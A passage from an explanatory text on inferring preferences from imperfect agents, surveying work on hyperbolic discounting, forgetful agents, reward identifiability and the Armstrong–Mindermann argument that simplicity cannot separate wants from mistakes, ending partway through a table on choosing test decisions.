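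With ten pulls to come, a perfect planner would try the other machine unless chocolate was worth more than 16.2, since one pull reveals what that machine gives and leaves nine more to use the knowledge. An agent that considers only the present pull (n = 0) stays with chocolate if it is worth more than 0.3 × 20 = 6. On the book's grid of values, which average about 10, after the agent chooses chocolate once, the perfect-planner model therefore estimates chocolate's value at about 20, while the model that allows a short horizon estimates about 15. The gap grows with the number of pulls. More pulls make exploring more valuable to an agent that looks ahead, so failing to explore is stronger evidence that chocolate is worth a lot or that the horizon is short.

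### Two walks to lunch

The 2016 paper by Evans and colleagues demonstrates the method most fully, using the two walkers described earlier. Alice gives in to the doughnuts on the short route to the café, while Beth takes the long way round. The second doughnut shop is identical to the one where Alice stops but nearer the starting point, so her walk is inefficient whichever food she prefers. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have had them sooner.

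Each candidate agent in the model has five components:

- the immediate and delayed rewards of each place to eat
- its initial beliefs, for example about which places are open
- its type, which is non-discounting, naive or sophisticated
- its discount constant k
- its noise precision α

The components have independent priors, each uniform over a bounded range. The program divides the continuous ranges into grids and computes the posterior for every combination of values. Evans and colleagues wrote the program in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that automatically inverts a simulation of the agent. Researchers can change the agent's flaws by editing a few lines of the simulation, without deriving a new inference method.

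In the first example, the observer knows that the agent, Alice, has accurate beliefs. The model infers from her walk that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it. But she cannot value it too much more, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

A simplified map, with k = 1 and a single reward for each place, shows how narrow this range is. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps away and the café 7. Later on the route, the other doughnut shop is 1 step away and the café 3. Alice sets out for the café if its value divided by 8 exceeds the doughnuts' value divided by 5, so the café must be worth more than 1.6 times as much. She gives in if the doughnuts' value divided by 2 exceeds the café's divided by 4, so the café must be worth less than twice as much. If each value is equally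 likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, only about 6 per cent of the combinations satisfy both conditions.

The second example drops the assumption that Beth's beliefs are accurate. Her long route could also lead to a noodle shop, which is closed. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. In the posterior, how much she values noodles is linked to what she believed about the shop. If she was fairly sure it was open, her walk is most probable when she values noodles highly. If she knew it was closed, how much she values noodles doesn't affect her route, so the walk gives no evidence about it.

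Beth's k and the value she puts on the café are linked in a similar way. If she had valued the café little, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, whatever her k. If she had valued it very highly and had a modest k, she could have walked past the doughnut shop without giving in, and would have had no reason for the detour. The detour is most probable when she values the café enough to want to go there, but not enough, given her k, to resist the doughnuts if she walked past them.

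In the third example, the observer sees one agent on three occasions. It eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, and the café visit is Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) that the agent prefers the café, although the agent chose doughnuts more often. Lowering the prior probability of high noise raises this posterior, because noise is the main alternative explanation of the detour. A model without time inconsistency concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts. It has to treat the detour as an error, so its predictions about what the agent will do next are very uncertain.

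### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences to check these inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the inferences with people's judgements, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

Their first experiment split 120 participants into two groups. One group saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's, in both cases after two earlier walks in which the same agent had gone directly to the café. Participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs. They rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. These were the explanations people had offered most often in a pilot study, such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanation that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

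In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks and did not know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and matched each to a condition in the model. For example, "She didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop" became a prior belief below 0.15 that this shop was open. For each condition, they calculated how probable the walk was if the condition held. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the participants'.

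Both rated time inconsistency below false beliefs and ordinary preferences, though it had come first in the earlier experiment. In the model, this is because temptation explains Alice's walk only under a narrow range of values. Most naive agents would go straight to the nearer doughnuts or walk past the others, while someone who doesn't know about the nearer shop would take Alice's walk under a wide range of values. Once the observer has seen two earlier trips to the café and knows that the agent is well informed, false beliefs and ordinary preferences lose most of their advantage as explanations.

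In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and said which place the agent preferred. Of these, 54 per cent chose the café, with a reported 95 per cent interval of ± 7 points. The model's probability was 0.59. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the result does not show that most people would choose the café. The interval may also be too narrow, because for 50 separate yes-or-no answers the standard error is about 7 points and the usual 95 per cent interval is about ± 14. The result is still evidence against the idea that people simply go by the number of visits, since most should then have said doughnuts.

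A share of 54 per cent is also not directly comparable with a probability of 0.59. If every participant had reached the model's conclusion and then named the more probable option, all 50 would have said the café. The two numbers should match only if people answer in proportion to their confidence, or if their opinions vary in a way that produces the same share. The experiment did not test either condition.

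In these experiments, people explained odd choices by false beliefs and temptation without being prompted to, and the model reproduced much of that pattern. This is useful to anyone who wants a machine to draw the conclusions a sensible onlooker would, but it does not show that those conclusions are true. Onlookers and the model could share a mistake, such as seeing temptation where there was only a change of mind. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether real people discount hyperbolically, because participants explained lunch choices rather than making them. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

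### The cost of trying everything

Enumeration computes the result for every combination on the grid. This gives the exact posterior for that grid, so it can't miss a plausible explanation that the grid contains. The total compute is the number of combinations times the compute needed to plan for each one.

Dynamic programming reduces the computation needed for planning by storing the values of situations that several paths lead to and reusing them. On a map of 25 squares with four possible moves, a ten-step plan involves only 250 combinations of square and steps remaining, so the planner needs a table of 1,000 action values. Tracking the delay for a hyperbolic discounter makes the table at most ten times as large.

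Uncertainty also adds states, because the agent's choice depends on what it knows as well as where it is. If three restaurants may each be open or closed, and the agent can find out only by looking, it can be in 27 states of knowledge on every square. If the agent foresees its own future errors, each value of the noise parameter α requires a new table of action values. If it instead plans as though it will choose perfectly from the next step on, its action values don't depend on α, so one table is enough.

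Dynamic programming doesn't reduce the number of parameter combinations. Three restaurants with two rewards each, one uncertain belief, k and α make nine quantities. With ten values for each, there are a billion combinations for every type of agent. The policy for each θ doesn't depend on the data, so the observer can compute it once, store it and reuse it for every new record of behaviour in the same environment. But this works only if the grid is small enough to compute once.

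Sampling methods avoid visiting every combination. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, the most common family, the program starts with one θ and repeatedly proposes a change. It always accepts a change to a more probable θ and sometimes accepts one to a less probable θ. The acceptance rule makes the time spent at each θ proportional to its posterior probability. The program therefore spends little time on improbable combinations, and it can use continuous values instead of a grid. But each proposal requires a new run of the planner. The sampler can also get stuck near one explanation when others fit just as well. For example, "likes doughnuts" and "likes the café but gives in" may both fit the data well, with only poor explanations in between, and a program that moves in small steps may take very long to get from one to the other.

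Particle methods suit a different difficulty, in which something inside the agent changes at every step and the observer cannot see it.

### Watching someone forget

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), for example, models an agent that acts well on its beliefs but forgets some of what it has seen. The agent starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward. At every step, the agent loses each memory of that object with probability θ. It recomputes its beliefs from the memories it still has, so losing one memory can undo a conclusion it reached long before.

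Simulated agents trained to do as well as their memories allow behave in recognisably different ways depending on θ. With θ = 0, an agent looks at the object once and goes to the correct arm. At 0.4, it stays to look several times. At 0.7, it often forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, it picks an arm at random without looking.

The observer knows the reward and the maze, and sees what the agent sees and does. It has to infer θ and, at every step, what the agent still remembers. An exact calculation would sum over all possible histories of forgetting. According to Zhu and colleagues, the amount of computation grows like |S|^t × t!, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps. For 20 states and ten steps, this expression is about 4 × 10¹⁹.

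They use a nested particle filter instead. For each candidate θ, the program keeps a set of simulated memories, called particles. At each step it does the following:

1. It lets every simulated memory decay at random, at the rate set by its θ, and adds the latest observation.
2. It works out what an agent with that memory would believe, and how probable the observed action would then be.
3. It increases the weight of memories that made the action probable and reduces the weight of the others.
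4. It reweights each θ by the average success of its memories.

Suppose the agent saw the object once, three steps ago, and now turns back. An agent that has forgotten the object turns back with probability 0.9, and one that remembers it does so with probability 0.05. If θ = 0.1, the agent has forgotten by now with probability 0.27, so it turns back with probability 0.28. If θ = 0.4, these probabilities are 0.78 and 0.72. If the two values of θ were equally probable before, the probability that θ = 0.4 is now 0.72. The observer also learns about the agent's present beliefs, since even if θ = 0.1, the probability that the agent has forgotten rises from 0.27 to 0.87. The particle filter approximates these numbers by counting weighted memories. With 11 values of θ, 100 memories for each, 20 states and ten steps, the paper's formula gives about 220,000 operations.

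Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose θ they had set to a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After 100 steps, the average error of the estimate was 0.0087. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the posterior did not clearly favor 0.4 or 0.6 for a while, because agents with these values often act alike. Inference was slower and less accurate when the agents' choices were very random.

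Unlike the lunch experiments, this kind of test has a known right answer. But the observer was given the correct model of the agent, including how it forgets, so the test shows only that the inference works when its assumptions hold. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

The method also leaves out half of the joint problem, since it assumes the reward is known. Inferring the reward too would be difficult mostly because of the computation required. Each value of θ needs its own policy, which the researchers obtained by reinforcement learning, a slow process. They computed all 11 policies in advance, and chose particles over a Markov chain method partly because a Markov chain would keep proposing new values of θ that needed new policies. With 20 candidate reward functions, they would have needed 220 policies.

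They also built an assistant that uses the running estimate to decide how to help. It can remind the agent of what it saw or, for a larger penalty, tell it what to do. It learned to leave agents with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones just before they had to choose an arm, and to give direct instructions to those who would forget a reminder immediately.

### When the goals are programs

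A grid works only if the observer can list the possible goals in advance. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) study a robot that cannot do this and has to learn a household task, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size", from one to three demonstrations. They represent each candidate goal as one of an unlimited number of short Python programs, each of which takes a description of the scene and returns the goals, subgoals and constraints for a planner.

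Their system therefore shows the demonstrations to a vision-language model, an AI model that handles images and text, and asks it to suggest candidate programs. The planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrated behaviour would be if that program were the goal. The system converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and returns them to the vision-language model with notes on what went wrong, and the model proposes a better set. After several rounds, the system keeps the program with the highest score.

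The scoring applies the Boltzmann rule first to the demonstrator's choice of strategy, such as putting the mug directly on the coaster or pulling the coaster closer first, and then to the choice of a movement that carries it out. Each choice has its own precision. Strategies that allow many easy movements are more probable than ones that need a single lucky movement. The planner also computes strategies that the demonstrator could have used but didn't. Without these, the system could not distinguish a detour that indicates a subgoal from one that is just the easiest way to the main goal.

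A correct score must also be higher for more specific goals that fit the demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator places a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright. "Put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" both fit. But if only 5 per cent of the easy ways to move the mug keep it upright, the demonstration is about 20 times as probable under the more specific goal. The system estimates such ratios by generating many movements for the looser goal and counting how many also meet the stricter one, with easier movements weighted more heavily.

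Zandonati and colleagues compared this with a version in which the vision-language model revised its own suggestions without the planner's scores. They used 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world and counted how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
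| With counting, conditions or complex selection | 3 | 24% | 14% |

On a real robot arm, the system found the right program for three of four long tasks from a single demonstration. With three demonstrations, it planned correct behaviour for new scenes 57 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent without the scores. Four tasks are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the direction agrees with the simulations.

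The resulting weights are only a rough posterior. They cover only the programs that the vision-language model generated, so a goal outside that set has no weight, however well it would have fitted. The score is also approximate, because the planner can sample only some of the possible strategies and movements. The system discards the weights at the end, although the robot could have used them to decide when to ask for another demonstration.

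This model assumes that, apart from noise, the demonstrator plans as well as the planner, whereas Evans and colleagues' model infers flaws in the demonstrator's planning. A detour counts as evidence for a subgoal whenever a more direct plan would have been better, so a person who takes the detour because they didn't think of the direct plan will look like someone who wanted to take it.

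## Explanations that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

When two explanations give every observed action the same probability, as with the tempted smoker and the contented one, more data cannot distinguish them. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the inferred reward. In the mildest cases, maximising any of the possible reward functions leads to the same actions, but in the worst, maximising one means doing the opposite of what would maximise another.

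### Noise and the size of rewards

The Boltzmann rule uses the precision α and the values Q only as a product. Doubling every reward doubles every value, so doubling the rewards and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An agent with α = 0.5 that chooses between 7 and 3 takes the better option with probability 0.88, and so does an agent with α = 0.25 that chooses between 14 and 6. The same is true of agents that foresee their own errors, because those errors depend on the same product. It also holds under discounting and short lookahead, which only change the weight of each reward.

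An observer can fix the scale of the rewards by choosing a unit. The nine-day procrastination problem does this by giving a day's work a reward of −1, so every other reward is measured relative to a day's work. Without such a unit, the data determine only the product α × R, and only the prior separates α from R.

This tie is harmless for a single agent with a single α, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, but it matters when comparing people. Someone who chooses erratically between two lunches may hardly care which one they get, or may care a great deal and choose carelessly. An observer deciding which of two people gets the last portion would need to know which explanation applies to each. The same problem arises within one person if α varies between situations. For example, a person may choose a house more carefully than a lunch,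 and then the observer cannot compare how much the two choices matter to them.

### Moving reward between states

Behaviour also leaves open where in a task the reward lies. Take any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with a potential of 0 once the task has ended. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here δ is the agent's exponential discount factor. In the corridor with a red door worth 4 and a blue door worth 10, there is no discounting, so δ = 1. Give squares 1, 2 and 3 the potentials 7, 8 and 9. The rewards then change like this:

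| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 to the red door | 3 | −4 |
| Square 1 to square 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Square 2 to square 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Square 2 to square 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Square 3 to square 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Square 3 to the blue door | 9 | 0 |

The shaped rewards describe someone who has no interest in the blue door and merely dislikes walking left, yet this person behaves exactly like the original one. Along any route, each potential is added once and subtracted once, except the starting square's, which is only subtracted. Every route from square 1 therefore loses 7. The value of going right falls from 7 to 0, and the value of going left falls from 3 to −4. The gap is still 4, and because the Boltzmann rule depends only on gaps, the choice probabilities stay the same.

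Conversely, two reward functions with the same Boltzmann policy must have action values that differ only by one number per state, the potential, because the choice probabilities in a state determine only the differences between its actions' values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when α and δ are known, a Boltzmann policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and another change that the paper calls S′-redistribution.

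The further change arises because an agent plans using each action's average reward over the places it might lead. A hiker who slips on a muddy path with probability 0.1 at each step behaves the same whether every step has a reward of −1 or only slips have a reward, of −10. An outcome that never happens contributes nothing to the average, so its reward can be anything.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to the maximum-entropy planner, which uses the same formula as the economists' agent with private bonuses. The paper also shows that the behaviour of an agent that never errs fits a different set of reward functions, all those with the same optimal actions. In the corridor, such an agent goes right from square 1 whenever the blue door is worth over 2 more than the red one, so the observer cannot tell a blue door worth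 10 from one worth 1,000. A noisy agent's error rate would reveal the difference if the observer knew α.

Potential shaping is harmless as long as the machine or adviser that uses the reward has the same δ and faces the same environment, because it changes every plan's total by the same amount. But a new environment can include moves that the observer never saw. For example, if the earlier barrier stands between squares 2 and 3, someone who tries to go right from square 2 stays where they are. The original reward function gives this move −1, like any other step, and so does the shaping formula (−1 + 8 − 8). But an observer who never saw a blocked move might have recorded only that going right from square 2 is worth 0. A planner with that reward will push against the barrier forever, because each push earns 0 while walking to the red door earns −6 in total.

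Restricting the reward function removes much of this freedom. If the observer assumes that every step carries the same penalty and that only the doors carry rewards, the shaped rewards in the table are ruled out. The observer could still add the same amount to both doors' rewards, or subtract it, without changing the predicted walk. Doors worth −90 and −96 produce the same walk as doors worth 10 and 4, because the person has to end at one of them, so the observer can't tell from the walk whether the person likes or dislikes what is behind the doors.

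### A known discount function is not enough

Potentials cancel under exponential discounting because each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same δ. With other discount functions, they cancel at one distance but not at another. Suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t), and someone adds 6 to the reward for entering a room and subtracts 12 from the reward for every action available there. When the agent is about to enter, the changes cancel, since 6 − 12/2 = 0. One step earlier they don't, since 6/2 − 12/3 = −1.

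Skalse and Abate prove that if the task is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, further corrections to earlier rewards can always restore the value each action should have. The proof works backwards from the last states, setting the new reward for each action to the value it should have minus the value the agent expects to get afterwards. These rewards depend on how the agent expects its later self to act, so potential shaping has a naive and a sophisticated version.

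Their Theorems 6 and 7 state that the policy of a sophisticated or naive agent with Boltzmann noise determines R only up to the matching version of shaping. Once the corrections are known to exist, this follows because the Boltzmann rule depends only on gaps. Even if the observer knows the agent's discount function, type and α exactly and has unlimited data, one number per state remains free. In a task with 20 states and three actions in each, the policy leaves 20 of the 60 rewards undetermined.

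This freedom does more harm than ordinary shaping if the observer wants to correct the agent's impatience. Suppose the same agent can take 5 now or start down a path that leads to 12 two steps later. It values the later reward at 12/3 = 4, so it usually takes the 5. A patient agent with these rewards would wait. Subtracting 4 from the immediate reward and 12 from the later one leaves 1 and 0. Both of the impatient agent's values fall by 4, so it behaves exactly as before, but a patient agent would now take the immediate reward. The observed choices fit both reward functions equally well, so they don't show whether the agent would be better off waiting.

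Theorem 8 generalises the example to any two discount functions that differ at some delay that can occur in the task. For some environment, every reward function can be paired with another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. The paired reward functions can also have different optimal policies for an exponential discounter, unless the observed agent discounts in the same way. The same is true if the observed agent discounts exponentially and the observer wants to know what someone with a different δ should do.

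That theorem needs only one troublesome environment, which might be rare. Theorem 9 covers every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps and gives the agent some influence over which state it reaches before the end, provided the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. The proof again uses a room, chosen so that the agent can steer towards or away from it and so that it does not come after any other such room. The proof adds x to the reward for entering and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for every action inside. No earlier choice affects the agent's chance of getting near the room, so any mismatch at longer distances changes all earlier options equally. With d(1) = 1/2 and x = 10, the impatient agent sees 10 − 20/2 = 0 at the door, while a patient one sees a loss of 10. A large enough x keeps the patient agent out whatever the room contains,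 and a large negative x draws it in.

A planner with a cut-off at n = 1 or more gives full weight to a reward one step away, as a patient agent does, so Theorem 9 does not separate the two. Theorem 8 does separate them if the task is longer than the cut-off. When the agent's only choice comes at the start, rewards beyond its horizon do not affect its behaviour, so they could have any value.

The backward construction works for any discount function and any set of action values, so if the reward function is unrestricted, behaviour in one such environment cannot identify the discount function either. For example, a non-discounting agent that gains 1 from buying a gym membership and loses 31 by exercising would make the same choices, with the same error rates, as the naive hyperbolic agent in the earlier gym example.

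The requirement of a fixed end excludes the corridor, where a person can turn back any number of times. Skalse and Abate show why such open-ended tasks are harder with an example in which an agent can repeatedly take a reward of 1 or begin a long wait for 100. Waiting looks better (3.3 against 3.0) if the agent expects always to take the 1, but taking the 1 now looks better (4.1 against 3.3) if it expects to wait next time. Every sophisticated policy in this task therefore has to be random. Skalse and Abate also give no exact description of the ambiguity for resolute agents, whose choices depend on how much time has passed while their rewards do not, although Theorems 8 and 9 cover these agents too.

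The theorems also concern one environment at a time, and behaviour in several environments can rule out reward functions that fit the behaviour in one. Finally, the theorems allow every possible reward function. A twin that rewards people for entering a room and then penalises everything they do there may be hard to believe, and an observer can give it a low prior probability, but the data will not lower that probability further.

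### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

Even if the discount function were known, it might not describe what the agent cares about. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that cares equally about all dates but has trouble foreseeing how good or bad a future event will be. Its behaviour looks like hyperbolic discounting. The derivation has four steps:

1. An event t steps away is really worth u. The agent imagines it and gets an estimate s = u + error. The error averages zero, and its variance grows in proportion to the delay, as σ²t.
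2. The agent knows that events of this kind are worth 0 on average, with variance v.
3. Both distributions are bell-shaped, so Bayes' rule gives a best guess of s × v/(v + σ²t). The fraction is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between events.
4. The errors average out, so the average guess is u × 1/(1 + kt), where k = σ²/v.

The last expression is the hyperbolic discount function, with k equal to the ratio of forecasting noise to real variation. If the two variances are equal, k = 1, so a reward of 4 one step away looks like 2 on average, and a reward of 8 four steps away looks like 1.6. A true hyperbolic discounter with the same k would give them the same values.

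Like a hyperbolic discounter, the agent reverses its preferences, but only because it sees the smaller reward more clearly as that reward gets closer. The reversal involves no struggle for self-control, so the agent sees no reason to restrict its later choices. A naive hyperbolic discounter sees no reason to do so either.

Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows the probability of every choice but assumes that the agent truly discounts. They prove that this scientist will estimate the discount function to be exactly 1/(1 + kt). In the proof, the scientist can fit a separate amount of noise for each pair of delays. An observer who assumes one α for all delays might notice a misfit, because as the later reward moves further into the future, the forecasting agent becomes certain to take an immediate positive reward, while a hyperbolic agent with a fixed α still makes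 occasional errors. But an observer who is unsure about the form of the noise cannot rely much on that difference.

The two explanations give the same reward function and the same discount function, but lead to different advice. In one of the paper's examples, a driver can swerve, for a loss of 2, or hit a pothole, for a loss of 4. Most potholes cause a loss of about 1, and this one is hard to see, so on average a driver estimates the loss at 1.3 and drives on. The driver would have welcomed a warning, but an observer who knew the pothole's size might wrongly conclude that the driver cared little about damage a few seconds away. Similarly, better information serves the aims of people who save too little because they cannot picture retirement, but it may change nothing if they care less about their later years.

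The hyperbolic shape depends on the assumption that variance grows in proportion to delay. If the noise is the same at every future delay and absent in the present, the result is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1. Discounting would be exponential only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption. The assumption that the average value is 0 also matters, because the agent shrinks its guesses towards the average for that kind of event. If the average is 1, an event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, and an event worth −1 looks pleasant if it is far enough away. A discount function that only shrinks rewards towards 0 cannot reproduce this.

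Limits on thinking can have the same effect as noisy forecasts. In another version of the model, an event's value has many components, and the agent can imagine only some of them. Suppose there are ten components, imagining one of them t days ahead takes t units of effort, and the agent has 20 units. It can imagine all ten components up to two days ahead, five at four days and one at 20 days. Its average response therefore falls to half its full strength at four days and a tenth at 20 days. To an observer, this behaviour would fit either an impatient agent or a short-sighted one.

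Some evidence favours the forecasting explanation. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. A fixed time preference would not change with the presentation. They also note that most experiments find only a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. This counts against sophisticated discounting, but fits naive discounting and poor foresight equally well. They expect poor foresight to coexist with true time preferences, so an observer who found that someone's choices fitted k = 1 would still have to work out how much of that k was a preference.

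### With unrestricted planners, any reward fits

In all the ties so far, the planners pursue their reward in some recognisable way. Without that requirement, any reward can fit the behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never occur, so more observations would add nothing. They then ask which pairs of planner and reward produce that policy.

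The answer is that every reward function belongs to such a pair. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and simply returns the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it takes one line. They also describe three degenerate pairs, all of which fit perfectly:

- An indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything. The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
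- A greedy planner, which looks only at the present step, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- An anti-greedy planner, which always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do, and always does it.

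Every plausible pair also has a negated twin, made up of the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before planning. If the original pair describes a smoker who wants to quit but gives in to temptation, the twin describes one who wants to keep smoking but plans against that goal, and so throws packets away and regrets each cigarette.

A machine that treated all these pairs as possible could not choose a safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that, for any policy the machine adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and reward function.

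### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A simplicity prior roughly halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a simplicity prior does not favour the believable pair of planner and reward. Any program that produces a pair fitting the person's behaviour can also produce their policy with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is just the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "return 1 if the person does this, and 0 otherwise", so the degenerate pairs are about as simple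 as any fitting pair can be.

The second step is that a believable pair needs more information than the policy contains. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable pair would have to divide each price into a part due to preference and a part due to bias. The degenerate pairs don't need this information, because they treat every action as perfect or every action as the worst possible.

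The first step is close to a proof, but Armstrong and Mindermann call the second a conjecture. They support it by noting that known biases are complex and that people have long failed to find a simple way to separate wants from mistakes. The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might plan for a reward, much as the person does. The believable pair would then need little extra code, which would make it as simple as the degenerate pairs, or a few bits simpler.

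A few bits could still matter, since a 20-bit advantage multiplies the prior odds by about a million. But differences of this size depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program for the believable pair is "0" and all other pairs need very long programs. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Enough data will outweigh the constant when theories make different predictions. Here all the pairs make the same predictions, so more data cannot remove the effect of the choice of language.

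Armstrong and Mindermann respond by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations add at most c bits to the length of a description. These operations include running a planner on a reward, turning a policy into a reward for following it, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The restriction is plausible because the operations take only a few lines in ordinary programming languages. But how small c should be is still a judgement, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

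The negated twin is the hardest case for a simplicity prior. A program that minimises a reward function is about as long as one that maximises it, and a reward function is about as long as its negation. Code length therefore doesn't show which of the two reward functions describes what the person wants.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the pair with a reward of 0, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the two to be similarly complex rules out all three pairs, but using the indifferent pair in half the states and the greedy pair in the other half would still meet that requirement.

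### Restricting the planner

In practice, observers consider only some planners. Evans and colleagues fit agents that may be naive, impatient, noisy or misinformed but all try to get what they value, which excludes indifferent and anti-greedy planners. In a simple choice, requiring α to be positive rules out the explanation that reverses the signs of both α and the values. For example, an agent with α = −0.5 and values of −7 and −3 takes the first option with probability 0.88, exactly like an agent with α = 0.5 and values of 7 and 3.

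Excluding the greedy pair also requires restricting the reward, because a planner with lookahead n = 0 is greedy and any family that includes n = 0 therefore contains it. The observer has to prevent the reward function from listing the person's actions one by one, for instance by attaching rewards only to places to eat. With both restrictions, the degenerate pairs disappear and the data can help choose among the remaining explanations.

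Armstrong and Mindermann agree that restrictions of this kind are the right approach, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will let an observer infer the rest. But they object that the restrictions cannot come from observation, since the excluded pairs predict the same behaviour as the ones that remain. They call the restrictions normative assumptions because they depend on a view about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

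Parts of the planner family can still be tested. An observer who assumes that people pursue what they value and that rewards attach to places can find that some combinations of reward and discounting fit the behaviour badly. Only the choice between explanations that fit identically has to rest on assumptions.

People make such assumptions about one another all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. But they also cite evidence that the agreement is incomplete. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds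 after hearing an argument.

Looking inside the agent might provide evidence that behaviour does not. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

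If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents it. For a human Alice, the observer would first have to find out which activity in her brain represents this chance.

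## Choosing test decisions that separate the parameters

An observer who can choose the agent's options doesn't have to wait for an informative decision. In the earlier example, an agent with α = 2 took a small reward 1 step away over a large one 4 steps away, which left four explanations about equally probable. Under these, the agent either values the small reward more (4 against 2), or values the small one at 4 and the large one at 8 but has a short lookahead or discounts the future. The observer can offer the same rewards again, either with both moved 3 steps further away or with both 1 step away.

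### Two more tests

The table gives the probability that the agent takes the small reward.

| Explanation | Delays 1 and 4 | Delays 4 and 7 | Delays 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the small one more | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lookahead n = 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

If both rewards come after the same delay, impatience gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other, so only an agent that prefers the small one will usually take it. If the agent takes the large one even once, the probability that it prefers the small one falls from 0.28 to 0.007.

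To compare tests, the observer can calculate how much evidence each trial gives on average. Every choice multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The average logarithm of this ratio, in units called nats, adds up over trials, and odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the agent is a hyperbolic discounter, a choice with delays 4 and 7 favours that explanation over the exponential one by

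0.401 × ln(0.401/0.646) + 0.599 × ln(0.599/0.354) = 0.124 nats

This makes about 24 trials. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these averages:

| True explanation | Rival | Delays 1 and 4 | Delays 4 and 7 | Delays 1 and 1 |
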